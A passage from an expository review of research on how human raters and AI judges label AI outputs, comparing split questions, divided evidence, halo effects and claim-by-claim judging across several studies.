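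So experienced raters without help did about as well as less experienced raters with quotations. Perhaps the quotations helped raters find the decisive passage, which they learn to do for themselves with experience. Or the better raters may have been more likely to keep coming back. Either way, a gain measured on new raters may not last.

Practice also makes the study's most impressive result harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues combined the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences with a majority vote of raters on the 280 difficult ones. This system was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences with unassisted raters from the first round, and on 91.3% with raters who had quotations. But the raters with quotations worked later, and some had taken part before. When the researchers repeated the comparison with two sets of experienced raters, the figures were 90.3% and 90.5%.

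A side experiment on pay suggests that some errors come from a lack of effort. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among unassisted raters, the bonus made no significant difference overall, but on the sentences the AI got wrong it raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% without giving them any new information. Among raters who could earn the bonus, quotations added 3.5 points instead of 6, and the gain was no longer significant.

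### Supplying evidence and dividing it

The DeepMind experiment mainly tested whether to supply evidence at all, because the unassisted raters had to find their own. The raters who did best saw one numbered list of quotations for the whole sentence and gave one rating, which is the "neither" condition among the four ways to set up a rating task. The result therefore doesn't support dividing the evidence.

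The claim-by-claim format came closer to dividing it, because each claim had its own summary with citations. But raters who saw this format also read the AI's arguments, and in some groups its verdicts. If the grouping helped and the arguments misled, the effects could have canceled out. For a clean test, the researchers would have had to put bare quotations under each claim, and none of the ten groups saw that. Every group also judged only accuracy, so the study has nothing to say about sorting evidence for several criteria. (Even with the right groups, detecting an interaction would probably take far more than 72 raters in each.)

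One comparison within the study does come close to isolating the effect of display. The assistant took its quotations word for word from the search snippets, so raters with quotations had the same source text as the group with search results alone, but with the most useful parts picked out. They scored 73.3%, compared with 68.7% for the search-only group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction we would expect if selecting evidence helps as well as making it available. Extra time doesn't explain the difference, because the search-only group took the longest.

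### Evidence that raters actually read

Evidence can't help a rater who doesn't look at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers separately varied whether the AI's answer included source links and whether it included an explanation.

| What came with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Average |
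|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Showing sources without an explanation gave the best average. Sources added about 8 points when there was no explanation but only about 4 when there was one. The 2×2 design crossed sources with explanations, and everyone answered a single question each time, so it doesn't test the effect of asking separate questions.

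Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Some said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which is a poor reason to believe it. When the AI was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. This may be because more careful people click more. Even those who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the linked pages tended to be accurate. Readers given a link still have to find the relevant passage on the page.

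People read far more when the evidence is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with an AI's verdict and two evidence documents that they could open with a click inside the task window. Of these people, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In early trials, which asked whether each claim was true, people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they instead asked whether people would use its verdict or do more research, and added a five-minute limit.

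In the main experiment, explanations did not significantly increase how often people accepted a wrong verdict. This differs from the over-reliance in the DeepMind study, possibly because the documents were so close at hand. But Warren and colleagues had no group without evidence, so they couldn't test that. Participants who read explanations also opened fewer documents. Only 55% to 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those who had no explanation.

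The order of the evidence may also matter. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets. The average claim had between 13 and 42 candidate sentences of evidence, depending on the dataset, but one to three were usually enough to settle it. They ranked all the candidate sentences so that the necessary ones came early, instead of showing people only the sentences a system had selected. In a controlled user study, people with the ranked list read fewer sentences and reached more accurate verdicts than people with a fixed selection.

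This changes the display while keeping a single question, as the view requires. But a fixed selection can leave out a sentence the reader needs, while a ranked list keeps everything available further down, so some of the improvement could come from having more evidence. Ranking also starts from a claim, so it can't help with an omission like the one in the fever reply.

### Errors that facts don't fix

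This view should hold up best in fact-checking, because the right answer usually depends on something a rater can look up. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a project Jain also led, tested a wider range of tasks, with 1,886 questions covering factual accuracy, specialist knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. On the questions the AI was least confident about, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

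Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. It improved by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct and by a non-significant 5.3 points where they were wrong. People mostly gained by adopting good answers and didn't become much better at catching bad ones. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result about quotations, because people here saw answers and explanations without a separate body of sources. But it means nobody has yet shown the same benefit from quotations across such a range of tasks.

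Xu and colleagues also tried having the AI break each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain ones to people. This raised accuracy by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts and by 25 points on questions about long texts. It did not improve accuracy on any of the three sets of questions about deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether anyone in it was being deceptive. More evidence is unlikely to help a rater who can see the whole conversation but doesn't know how to interpret it.

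### Colored boxes on street scenes

A trial with images is a purer example of changing the display while keeping the question the same. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, asked 120 people to correct boxes that an AI had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in driving scenes. Half saw ordinary boxes. The other half saw the same boxes with colored borders, ranging from blue where the AI's uncertainty about the position was low to red where it was high. The researchers drew their own reference boxes and scored each person by how closely the corrected boxes overlapped with them, with 100% meaning a perfect match.

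The AI's boxes started at 86.9%. People raised this to 88.28% with ordinary boxes and to 88.98% with colored ones. The difference is only 0.7 points, but the colors made the improvement from people's corrections about 50% larger. The result was significant on the researchers' one-tailed test (p = .015), which looks for a difference in one direction only, and also on a two-tailed test (p = .030). People with colored boxes were also 7.2% faster, but this was significant only on the one-tailed test.

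The colors seem to have worked by changing where people looked. People given ordinary boxes tended to adjust the ones that were already good and leave the doubtful ones alone, while people given colored boxes did the reverse. The benefit was concentrated in the harder images. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues controlled for the initial quality of the AI's boxes, the gain across all images was no longer significant (p = .136), but the gain on images of medium or high difficulty still was.

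For written answers, the nearest equivalent would be highlighting. But the colors marked doubtful parts of the AI's output, so people with colored boxes had extra information about its uncertainty as well as a different display. The colors could also mislead if the AI were confidently wrong, because people made fewer corrections to blue boxes. And the score covered only objects that already had a box, so the trial didn't measure whether people noticed a car that the AI had missed.

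## The case that questions and evidence must be divided the same way

People who take the third view doubt that a rater will make three judgments just because a form has three boxes. They also doubt that sorting the evidence helps much when the form asks only one question. They expect labels to improve when a developer divides both the questions and the evidence, because each change removes an obstacle that the other leaves in place.

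On the "questions only" screen for the fever reply, the rater reads the reply and the three documents and forms a general impression that the reply is clear and mostly right. To answer the accuracy question from the evidence, the rater then has to search the documents for the passages on fluids, clothing and the medicine. The questions about completeness and safety each require another search. Using the general impression takes no time, so a rater who is tired or earns a fixed fee per item will probably rely on it and give three similar scores. These scores share the same errors, so averaging them does very little to reduce those errors.

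The "evidence only" screen cuts out most of the searching, because the paragraph on babies under three months now appears under the safety heading. But the rater still has to combine three sets of passages into one verdict, and each rater will use private weights to do it.

On the "both" screen, each question appears beside its own short passages. Checking these passages takes much less time, so answering from an overall impression loses its main advantage, which is speed. A fixed rule then combines the answers.

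The weak point in this account is its assumption that raters rely on impressions because searching is tedious. If they do it for another reason, putting the evidence beside the question may not stop them.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, a consistent error in how people rate other people. CiteOriginal's *Quoted Definition* reproduces passages in which he wrote that raters tended to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling colored their judgments of particular qualities. They were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". The usual symptom of the halo effect is a high correlation between scores for qualities that ought to be distinct.

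If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, asking separate questions without dividing the evidence should add little. The halo effect gives no clear prediction for dividing the evidence under a single question, because that question asks for a general verdict anyway. When both are divided, the prediction depends on how literally we take "unable". If raters can't separate qualities at all, their impression of the reply will influence every verdict even with the right paragraph in front of them. But if they can and usually don't bother, showing them that paragraph may be enough to get them to judge each quality separately.

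Correlated scores can be accurate, though. The fever reply is bad on both completeness and safety, and a good answer is often good in several ways. Psychologists call this true halo, as opposed to the illusory halo that raters add. The two are so hard to tell apart that some psychologists have urged applied researchers to stop using halo measures as outcomes. So when the correlation between two criteria falls, we need gold labels to know whether the ratings have improved.

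### Matching the display to the task

Researchers who design cockpit instruments have a principle that covers questions and evidence together. In *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, Wickens and Carswell (1995) advise placing displays close together when people need them for the same task or mental operation. In *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, Andre and Wickens (1989) write that people who need one piece of information and must ignore the rest do better when the displays are further apart. Displays can be "close" in color or format as well as in distance.

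Part of the case rests on experiments in which people moved a lever left or right according to a letter in the middle of a display. People responded more slowly when neighboring letters signaled the opposite movement, and the delay grew as the neighbors got closer. Nearby information can evidently interfere even when people know it is irrelevant.

An overall judgment needs a close display because the rater combines many sources into one response. Criterion-level judgments have less need of one, since each answer has its own source. The principle therefore favors "neither" and "both", where the questions and the evidence match, over "questions only" and "evidence only", where they don't. In an invented example, label accuracy is 74% for "neither", 70% for each of the mismatched conditions and 76% for "both". The interaction is then (76 − 70) − (70 − 74), or +10 points.

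This prediction is stronger than the strict claim, which requires only that separate questions do no good without divided evidence. Under this prediction, a developer who makes only one of the changes does worse than one who makes none. However, the principle gives no reason to expect "both" to beat "neither", since questions and evidence are well matched in each. In the example, these two conditions differ by only 2 points, so a study that compared only them could easily miss an interaction five times as large.

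Evidence for the principle is mixed even for cockpits. In three experiments, Andre and Wickens had people monitor readings related to an aircraft's stability. Some questions were about how likely the aircraft was to stall, which meant combining readings, and others were about the value of a single reading. The effects of color followed the principle, but the effects of distance didn't. How close the relevant readings were to irrelevant ones seemed to matter most for both kinds of question. If raters are similar, removing the guideline's pages on older children would help whether they answered one question or three. That benefit would come from better evidence and wouldn't depend on matching the questions to it.

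Three documents in a row also may not make a "close" display, because the passages a rater needs for an overall verdict may be pages apart.

Cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 in an analysis of research on graphs and tables, leads to similar predictions for a different reason. TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* explains that people solve problems better when the form of the information matches the task, because they don't have to mentally convert one into the other. A rater in the "questions only" condition has to sort the evidence mentally, and a rater in the "evidence only" condition has to merge it. But sorting three long documents takes much more work than merging three short lists, so on this theory "evidence only" might do little harm, or might even work better than "neither" by saving the rater some searching.

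Umanath and Vessey (1991), in *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, tested the theory on bankruptcy prediction, a task with one overall verdict. When there was more information, people did better with schematic faces than with graphs or tables. A schematic face is a simple drawing in which each feature, such as the curve of the mouth, stands for one number. Because the face merges all the numbers into one image, the result suggests that a single question works best with merged evidence. For the fever reply, the nearest equivalent would be a short summary of all three documents, which none of the four conditions provides.

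The table compares what each theory predicts relative to the "neither" condition.

| Theory | Separate questions alone | Divided evidence alone | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | Little or no gain | No clear prediction | Gain if sorted passages weaken the general impression |
| Proximity compatibility | Loss | Loss | No clear prediction |
| Cognitive fit | Loss from sorting mentally | Small loss, or a gain if it saves enough searching | Gain if it saves enough searching |

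All three theories are compatible with a positive interaction, but none of them comes from watching people check a long text against documents.

### Separate tasks with different evidence

The closest test on machine-written text is a study of systems that turn structured data into sentences. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, took 100 outputs from each of three systems and had three crowdworkers rate each output on three criteria:

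- Informativeness: does the output give all the useful information in the input data?
- Naturalness: could a native speaker have produced it?
- Quality: how good is it overall, considering grammar, fluency, adequacy (another word for informativeness) and other important factors?

The researchers collected the ratings in two ways. In the combined version, crowdworkers saw the input and the output and rated all three criteria in one task. In the separate version, each criterion had its own task, and the people rating naturalness didn't see the input, because they didn't need it.

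They also tried three scales. The first was a six-point Likert scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which raters score an output relative to a reference sentence with a fixed score, so an output that seems twice as good gets twice the score. The third, RankME, adds a ranking of the competing outputs to magnitude estimation. The table shows how the correlations between criteria changed from the combined version to the separate one.

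| Pair of criteria | Likert | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 → −0.01 | 0.44 → −0.03 | 0.28 → −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 → −0.18 | 0.03 → −0.07 | 0.09 → −0.08 |

When raters judged the criteria in separate tasks, naturalness and quality became almost unrelated, and raters had judged these two from different evidence. Informativeness and quality, which they judged from the same evidence, became more closely related on every scale. Novikova and colleagues suggest that this pair stayed correlated because raters saw the input in both tasks. If separate tasks were enough to make judgments independent, both correlations should have fallen. Separating the questions may therefore work only when the evidence is separated too.

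This is only a hint, because raters judged naturalness both in a separate task and without the input, and no group judged it in a separate task with the input still visible. Another problem is that the definition of quality explicitly includes adequacy, so quality and informativeness should be correlated even if every rating is perfect. The definition also includes fluency, so quality and naturalness should be correlated to some extent, and a correlation of zero may be too low. Perhaps people who rated quality with the input in view concentrated on checking the facts and forgot about style. Without gold labels, we can't tell whether the separate ratings were more accurate.

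The figures on agreement between raters are better evidence for the halo effect. In the combined version, raters hardly agreed with each other on the Likert scale, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. Yet the correlation between naturalness and quality was 0.54. If that correlation came from real differences between the texts, several raters should have noticed the same differences and agreed about them. More likely, each rater formed a personal impression and used it for both scores. Some raters may simply give high scores for everything, but that should also have linked informativeness to quality, and the correlation between those two was zero on this scale. If different people did the separate tasks, however, one person's impression could not affect both scores, whatever evidence was on the screen.

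Another result counts against the strict claim. People rating quality saw the input in both versions, so for them only the separation changed. Their agreement still rose from 0.02 to 0.41 on the Likert scale, from 0.22 to 0.60 with magnitude estimation and from 0.10 to 0.68 with RankME. Separating the questions evidently improved agreement without any change to the evidence. A defender of the third view could reply that giving each question its own task separates them much more than giving each its own box on the same form. That seems right, but it also means that separate tasks might have the effect that sorting the evidence is supposed to have.

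The researchers also asked raters to tick a box if an output had added information or left some out. Different systems did best on added information and on missing information. A developer worried about omissions like the one in the fever reply would do well to ask raters about them directly.

### Rating criteria together or one at a time

In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) varied whether workers rated criteria separately or together, but always showed them the full text. Japanese crowdworkers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles, all written by humans, on five-point scales for coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Each task covered either one criterion or all five.

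The average scores were nearly the same in both versions, but the scores for different criteria were closer together when workers gave them at the same time. The variance between one worker's scores for a text fell 37% for reviews, from 0.538 to 0.338, and 28% for profiles, from 0.558 to 0.404. Ito and Kashima interpret this as a halo effect.

Some of the extra variance in the one-at-a-time version could be noise. The researchers released the tasks for different criteria on different days, and a worker who became stricter from one day to the next would have given more varied scores without distinguishing the criteria any better. Coherence, organization and readability also overlap, so similar scores might well be correct. Even so, the result makes it harder to argue that separating the criteria has no effect unless the evidence changes too. Separate ratings cost twice as much per text, because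 workers earned 2 cents for rating each criterion alone and 5 cents for rating all five together.

Ito and Kashima then used statistics to try to remove the halo from the collected ratings. Their basic model estimates each text's quality from several workers' ratings, allowing for strict and lenient workers. The corrected model adds a term for each worker's general impression of each text and assumes that a worker's scores vary equally on every criterion. They applied both models to ratings from groups of five to ten workers and measured how well the results matched the "true" ranking of the texts.

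For reviews, the corrected model gave better estimates of general quality at every group size. With ten workers, the correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.31 to 0.60. For profiles, it did better at five of the six group sizes, and with ten workers the correlation rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Estimates for individual criteria were less dependable. With ten workers, the correlation for the coherence of reviews rose from 0.08 to 0.52 after the correction, but the correlation for the overall criterion on profiles fell from 0.58 to 0.38.

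These figures depend on a "true" quality for each text, which was the average of 100 ratings that workers had given one criterion at a time. One-at-a-time rating is therefore correct by definition, and the study can't show that it is more accurate. If the correction also worked against independent gold labels, developers could reduce the halo effect without sorting any evidence. But the correction could only adjust for impressions, so if every rater missed the paragraph about young babies, no model could recover it from their scores.

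### Nine criteria that behaved almost as one

Scores on separate criteria can move closely together, as they did when a global bank compared ten platforms for building AI agents. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, November 2026) describes the comparison, in which a panel watched live demonstrations and scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine criteria, including memory, planning, tool use and ease of use.

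Ali and colleagues measured how closely the nine scores moved together with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For k criteria it is:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the criteria's variances / variance of the total score)

If the nine criteria were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the separate variances, and alpha would be 0. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be about nine times that sum, and alpha would be close to 1. In the bank's data, the separate variances add up to about 26 and the variance of the total is about 198, 7.6 times as large, so alpha is 9/8 × (1 − 26/198), or 0.98.

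Such a high figure suggests that panelists weren't measuring nine separate things. It would be desirable in a test of a single skill, where all the questions should measure the same thing. Ali and colleagues estimate that the form captured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs", and attribute this to a halo effect from the general impression each demonstration made. Eight of the nine criteria had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total score. The exception was ease of use, at 0.66, so panelists could separate at least one quality from the rest.

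True halo could account for part of this. Five platforms had totals between 61.7 and 69.2 out of 90, and the other five between 32.0 and 43.0. If the top five really were better at most things, scores on different criteria would correlate even if every rating were accurate. Alpha also came from panel averages, which hide much of the variation between individual panelists. The bank didn't keep the individual scores, so nobody can check how closely the panelists agreed.

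Ali and colleagues recommend collecting separate evidence for each criterion, such as execution logs, evaluation dashboards and records of what an agent has stored in memory. They also recommend scoring the criteria in separate sessions or giving them to specialist sub-panels. These suggestions are sensible, but the bank hasn't tested them, and if it adopted them all at once, it couldn't tell which had helped. Logs would also give panelists facts that weren't in the demonstration, so any improvement might come from having more evidence.

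### Tools that make both changes at once

Designers of rating tools often combine the two changes in a similar way. An interface presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, uses an AI judge to pick out the fragments of an output that bear on a chosen criterion. The judge describes what each fragment does, rates it as positive or negative, and explains why. When the user switches criteria, the interface highlights different fragments, so each question has its own evidence from the output.

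The designers tested the interface with ten people who had worked on language-model projects. They looked for problems in an AI judge's evaluations of short horror stories and advertisements. Each person also used a comparison version, in which the judge gave every output one score and one written justification for the criterion. It still highlighted the relevant fragments, and the justification summarized the same fragment-by-fragment comments. The two versions therefore differed in whether they showed the comments separately or as a summary.

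People found 48% more problems with the evaluations when the comments were separate than when they were combined (an average of 3.4 compared with 2.3, p = .04). With separate comments, they found fewer problems with the stories and advertisements themselves (2.7 compared with 3.6), but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Some said they lost sight of the bigger picture when they read fragment by fragment.

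This is encouraging for people who check AI judges, but it provides little evidence about how separating the questions interacts with separating the evidence. The main comparison used a single criterion for each kind of text, so it didn't vary whether the questions were separate. The study also counted the problems people listed but didn't use gold labels to check whether each complaint was right.

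In another test, an AI judge picked the response that people preferred from each pair 80.1% of the time when it judged by fragments, compared with 75.5% when it gave each response a single score from 1 to 5. But the designers counted ties as errors, and two responses are more likely to tie on a five-point score than on the share of fragments that are positive. The finer scale could explain some of the gain.

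Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, would stop asking experts for an overall score altogether. Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that a single score for a long answer is hard to produce and hard to interpret, while experts who see an AI's verdict first tend to over-rely on it. Dietz's alternative is to have experts write down the short facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer needs, and to have an AI check which answers contain them. The prototype works in five steps:

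1. The expert reads outputs from several systems, preferably in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights important passages or types notes.
2. The expert marks each fact as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. An AI rewrites the fact as a self-contained question, which the expert can edit.
4. The AI shows quotations from the outputs that match the fact, with a grade for how well each one covers it. If the matches are too broad or too narrow, the expert changes the wording.
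5. The AI checks every output for every fact, and the expert inspects the resulting ranking of systems.

For the fever reply, one required fact would be the emergency rule for young babies. The AI would find no matching quotation in the reply, so the rule would show up as missing.

The method depends on the expert thinking of the fact. Experts get their ideas partly from reading AI outputs, so if no output mentions emergency care, the expert may not think of it either. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a related paper from the University of New Hampshire, raises the same problem as an objection to ordinary grading, since people's criteria shift as they grade and can depend on which outputs they see. Dietz also accepts that the facts apply to only one query, so every new medical question needs a new list.

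Dietz's tool divides the questions very finely and places matching quotations under each one. But the quotations come from the AI outputs, not from the guideline or the leaflet, so the expert has to check the medical sources when writing the facts. Dietz doesn't report a user study, so we don't know whether experts write better facts when they can see the quotations, or whether the finished list produces more accurate labels than an expert's overall score.

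## The case that the best format depends on what the label measures

Dietz's tool can report that the emergency rule is missing only if an expert has put the rule on the list. More generally, the fourth view is that splitting a judgment into parts helps when the parts cover everything the label is supposed to measure, but can do harm when they leave something out, because raters may stop looking for whatever isn't on the form. Different labels measure different things, so no format is best for all of them.

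An incomplete list of checks can limit label accuracy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 20% of replies fail only because they omit something. A rater who checks every sentence without a mistake will still pass all of these replies, so label accuracy can't exceed 80%. A rater who answers one overall question will do better, despite some mistakes, if they notice enough omissions to be right 85% of the time.

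An overall question also lets raters account for problems that nobody thought to list. For example, a reply about a fever could do well on the form's three questions about accuracy, completeness and safety but put the emergency warning in its ninth paragraph, where a worried parent may never reach it.

Adding a question about completeness only partly solves the problem, because the list of what a complete reply contains has to come from the guideline, not the reply. A designer therefore has to decide which text to split, as well as how finely.

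If this view is right, the interaction between separate questions and divided evidence may vary by label. It could be large for completeness and zero for accuracy, in which case an average over the two would be inaccurate for both.

### Four designs for an AI judge

The most direct test of this view used AI judges. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Xinran Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley, gave each judge a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The judge had to return one verdict on the candidate: supported by the reference, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang compared four sets of instructions:

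- **Split the answer:** list the claims in the candidate answer and check each one against the reference.
- **Overall rubric:** consider correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to stylistic bias, without listing claims.
- **Split the reference:** list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- **Split both:** make both lists and do both checks.

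Zhang constructed the labels instead of collecting them from raters. For each of 200 questions from three public datasets, there were two candidate answers, which makes 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was always a word-for-word copy of the reference, with the label "supported". The other depended on the dataset:

- ASQA has ambiguous questions, and its references cover several readings of each. The second candidate answered only the first half of the readings and had the label "partially supported".
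- QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. The second candidate gave the first half of the list and had the same label.
- TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The second candidate was a false answer with the label "unsupported".

The copies were easy to judge. Every design accepted at least 94% of them, so nearly all the differences between designs come from the second candidates.

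### One half-complete answer

One ASQA question is when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch didn't begin until 26 October 1928. The candidate gives only the first date, so its label is "partially supported". Zhang reports how Anthropic's Opus 4.6 judged the candidate under three of the designs.

When the judge split the answer, it had only one claim to check, that construction started on 28 July 1923. The reference confirms this, so the judge returned "supported", which is wrong under the constructed label.

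With the overall rubric, the judge compared the two texts as wholes, identified the missing date and returned "partially supported". But it described the date as supplementary and gave the answer 4 out of 5.

Splitting the reference gives two claims, one for each date. The candidate covers only the first, and the judge again returned "partially supported".

Splitting both the answer and the reference into claims should show no errors in the answer's list and a gap in the reference's. The judge then has all the information it needs, but the instructions don't say how to combine the two lists. Zhang doesn't give a verdict for this example, but across all the half-complete ASQA answers, Opus recognized 80% as partial when it made both lists and 95% when it listed only the reference's claims. Perhaps listing confirmed claims makes the judge more lenient about a gap.

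### Results on the three datasets

The table shows Zhang's results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The last column covers only the 200 half-complete ASQA answers.

| Design | TruthfulQA | QAMPARI | ASQA | ASQA, half-complete only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 97.8% | 92.8% | 56.5% | 16.0% |
| Overall rubric | 96.8% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 46.5% |
| Split the reference | 97.3% | 99.5% | 93.3% | 87.0% |
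| Split both | 98.0% | 98.8% | 80.3% | 61.0% |

A judge that checked claims perfectly but ignored omissions would be right on exactly half of the ASQA rows. GPT-4.1 did only slightly better when it split the answer. Across four judges, splitting the answer scored 7.25 to 15.5 points below the overall rubric on ASQA. Splitting the reference, which Zhang tried with three of the judges, scored 12.5 to 21.3 points above the rubric. For GPT-4.1, splitting the reference did better than the rubric on 84 questions and worse on one. It used 28% to 29% more tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write).

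Opus had the smallest gap between splitting the answer and the overall rubric, recognizing 55.5% of the half-complete answers even when it split only the answer. Newer models may detect more omissions without being prompted to look for them.

On QAMPARI, these two designs ranked in the same order, but the gap was at most 7 points. Half a list is easy to recognize beside the whole list, so the overall rubric was already close to perfect and splitting the reference could help only a little.

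The result was reversed on TruthfulQA, where splitting the answer into claims was 0.5 to 3.25 points better than using the overall rubric. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges. In one example, the question is which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer is the right. Opus correctly called the candidate answer unsupported when it split the answer, but gave it partial credit with the overall rubric. Zhang suggests that checking claim by claim helps a judge detect contradictions but doesn't give it a list of what is missing.

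The overall rubric named completeness, while the main instructions for splitting the answer didn't, which could explain the difference in results. Zhang therefore tested other wordings on 50 ASQA rows, including one that told the judge to focus on "factual accuracy and completeness". Naming completeness evidently wasn't enough to close the gap, since Opus was right on 78% of the rows with every version of splitting the answer, compared with 88% to 94% for versions of the overall rubric.

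Another check suggests that the form itself matters. Zhang kept the overall rubric but made the judge fill in the fields from the split-answer design, such as "supported claims" and "unsupported claims". Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1, although both judges had instructions to record missing points under "unsupported claims". The split-answer design had scored 78% and 58% on the same rows. The drops are four and five rows out of 50, so they could be noise, but form designers should consider that a judge may follow the headings more closely than the instructions above them.

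### A looser label reverses the order

Someone who asked when construction started on the bridge might be satisfied with the answer 28 July 1923. Zhang labeled 60 rows, 20 from each dataset, by whether the answer was factually correct. These labels differed from the constructed ones on nine rows, all of them half-complete ASQA answers that Zhang considered supported.

The table shows how many of the 60 rows each judge got right, first under the constructed labels and then under Zhang's own.

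| Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 53 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 48 → 55 |
| Overall rubric | 55 → 52 | 50 → 53 | 50 → 53 |
| Split the reference | 59 → 50 | 56 → 51 | 55 → 52 |

Splitting the answer moved ahead of the overall rubric for every judge, and splitting the reference went from first to last. But splitting the answer and the overall rubric are only one or two rows apart, and the labels come from one person who may have known the judges' verdicts, so the table can't show which design would agree best with people in general.

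It does show how the reversal happens. When Opus split the reference, its score fell by nine, which is possible only if it had flagged all nine omissions. Its verdicts stayed the same, but nine of them went from right to wrong because the label now rewarded something else. (Choosing the gold label is a problem for any accuracy figure.)

A strict list can also reject many answers that a developer would want to keep. Zhang had Opus and Sonnet 4.6 write their own answers to 50 ASQA questions and labeled the full answers "supported". Judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of them, depending on the judge and on which model wrote the answer. Some of these rejections were probably correct, because the answers left out part of the reference. But a developer checking whether an answer is useful may not care whether it covers every reading of the question.

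### What the judges had in front of them

All of Zhang's judges received the same three texts in the same layout, so the display did not vary. By that standard, every design used undivided evidence, and splitting the reference seems to change only the questions. Its gain of 12.5 to 21.3 points then counts against the strict claim that changing the questions has no effect unless the evidence is divided too.

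But splitting the reference also resembles dividing the evidence, because the judge turns one text into separate facts and checks the answer against each. On this reading, the result fits the third view, since each small question comes with its own piece of evidence. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because each item on the list is both a question and a piece of evidence.

Either way, the division was an instruction to a model, not a screen shown to a person. The judge had to make the list itself, while a rater with divided evidence gets one that somebody else has prepared. The judge also had very little to search. With the overall rubric, GPT-4.1 used about 410 tokens per ASQA row, or roughly 300 words, including the instructions and its own reply. A rater with three medical documents has much more to search, so it matters much more whether the display shows the right paragraph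 or leaves it out.

None of the four designs asked for separate verdicts on correctness and completeness. Even the judges that split both texts had to return a single label.

### Scoring correctness and completeness separately

To judge a legal answer, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) first splits it into separate assertions, then has the judge add an entry for each important piece of information the answer left out. It scores relevance and completeness separately, so omissions count even though the judge began with the answer.

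In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) test DeCE, a method that runs two separate checks, on 224 questions about US law. Expert attorney editors wrote a gold answer to each question, and these answers separate required information from material that is merely helpful.

To score correctness, an AI judge splits the model's answer into factual elements and checks each against the whole gold answer. To score completeness, it turns the required information into a list of criteria and checks whether the answer meets each one. In an example about medical malpractice in Minnesota, the gold answer supports four of the answer's six elements, so correctness (P) is 0.67. The answer meets three of four criteria, so completeness (R) is 0.75. A standard formula called F2 combines the two and gives more weight to completeness:

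F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

This gives 0.73 for the example. If the two scores were swapped, it would give 0.68.

Yu and colleagues compared DeCE and several other methods with the judgments of four legal experts. All the AI judges in the table used the same underlying model and had the gold answer.

| Method | What the judge assesses | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | The whole answer, from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |
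| RAGChecker | Claims in the answer and in the gold answer | 0.38 |
| G-Eval | Correctness and completeness, as general criteria | 0.42 |
| GPTScore | Correctness and completeness, as general criteria | 0.48 |
| DeCE | Claims in the answer, and required points in the gold answer | 0.78 |

RAGChecker also checks claims in both directions, yet it tracked the experts' judgments little better than a single score did. Yu and colleagues point out that it treats all claims as equally important, while DeCE's completeness check uses only the required claims. This supports the fourth view, since agreement with the experts seems to depend on whether the parts match what they valued.

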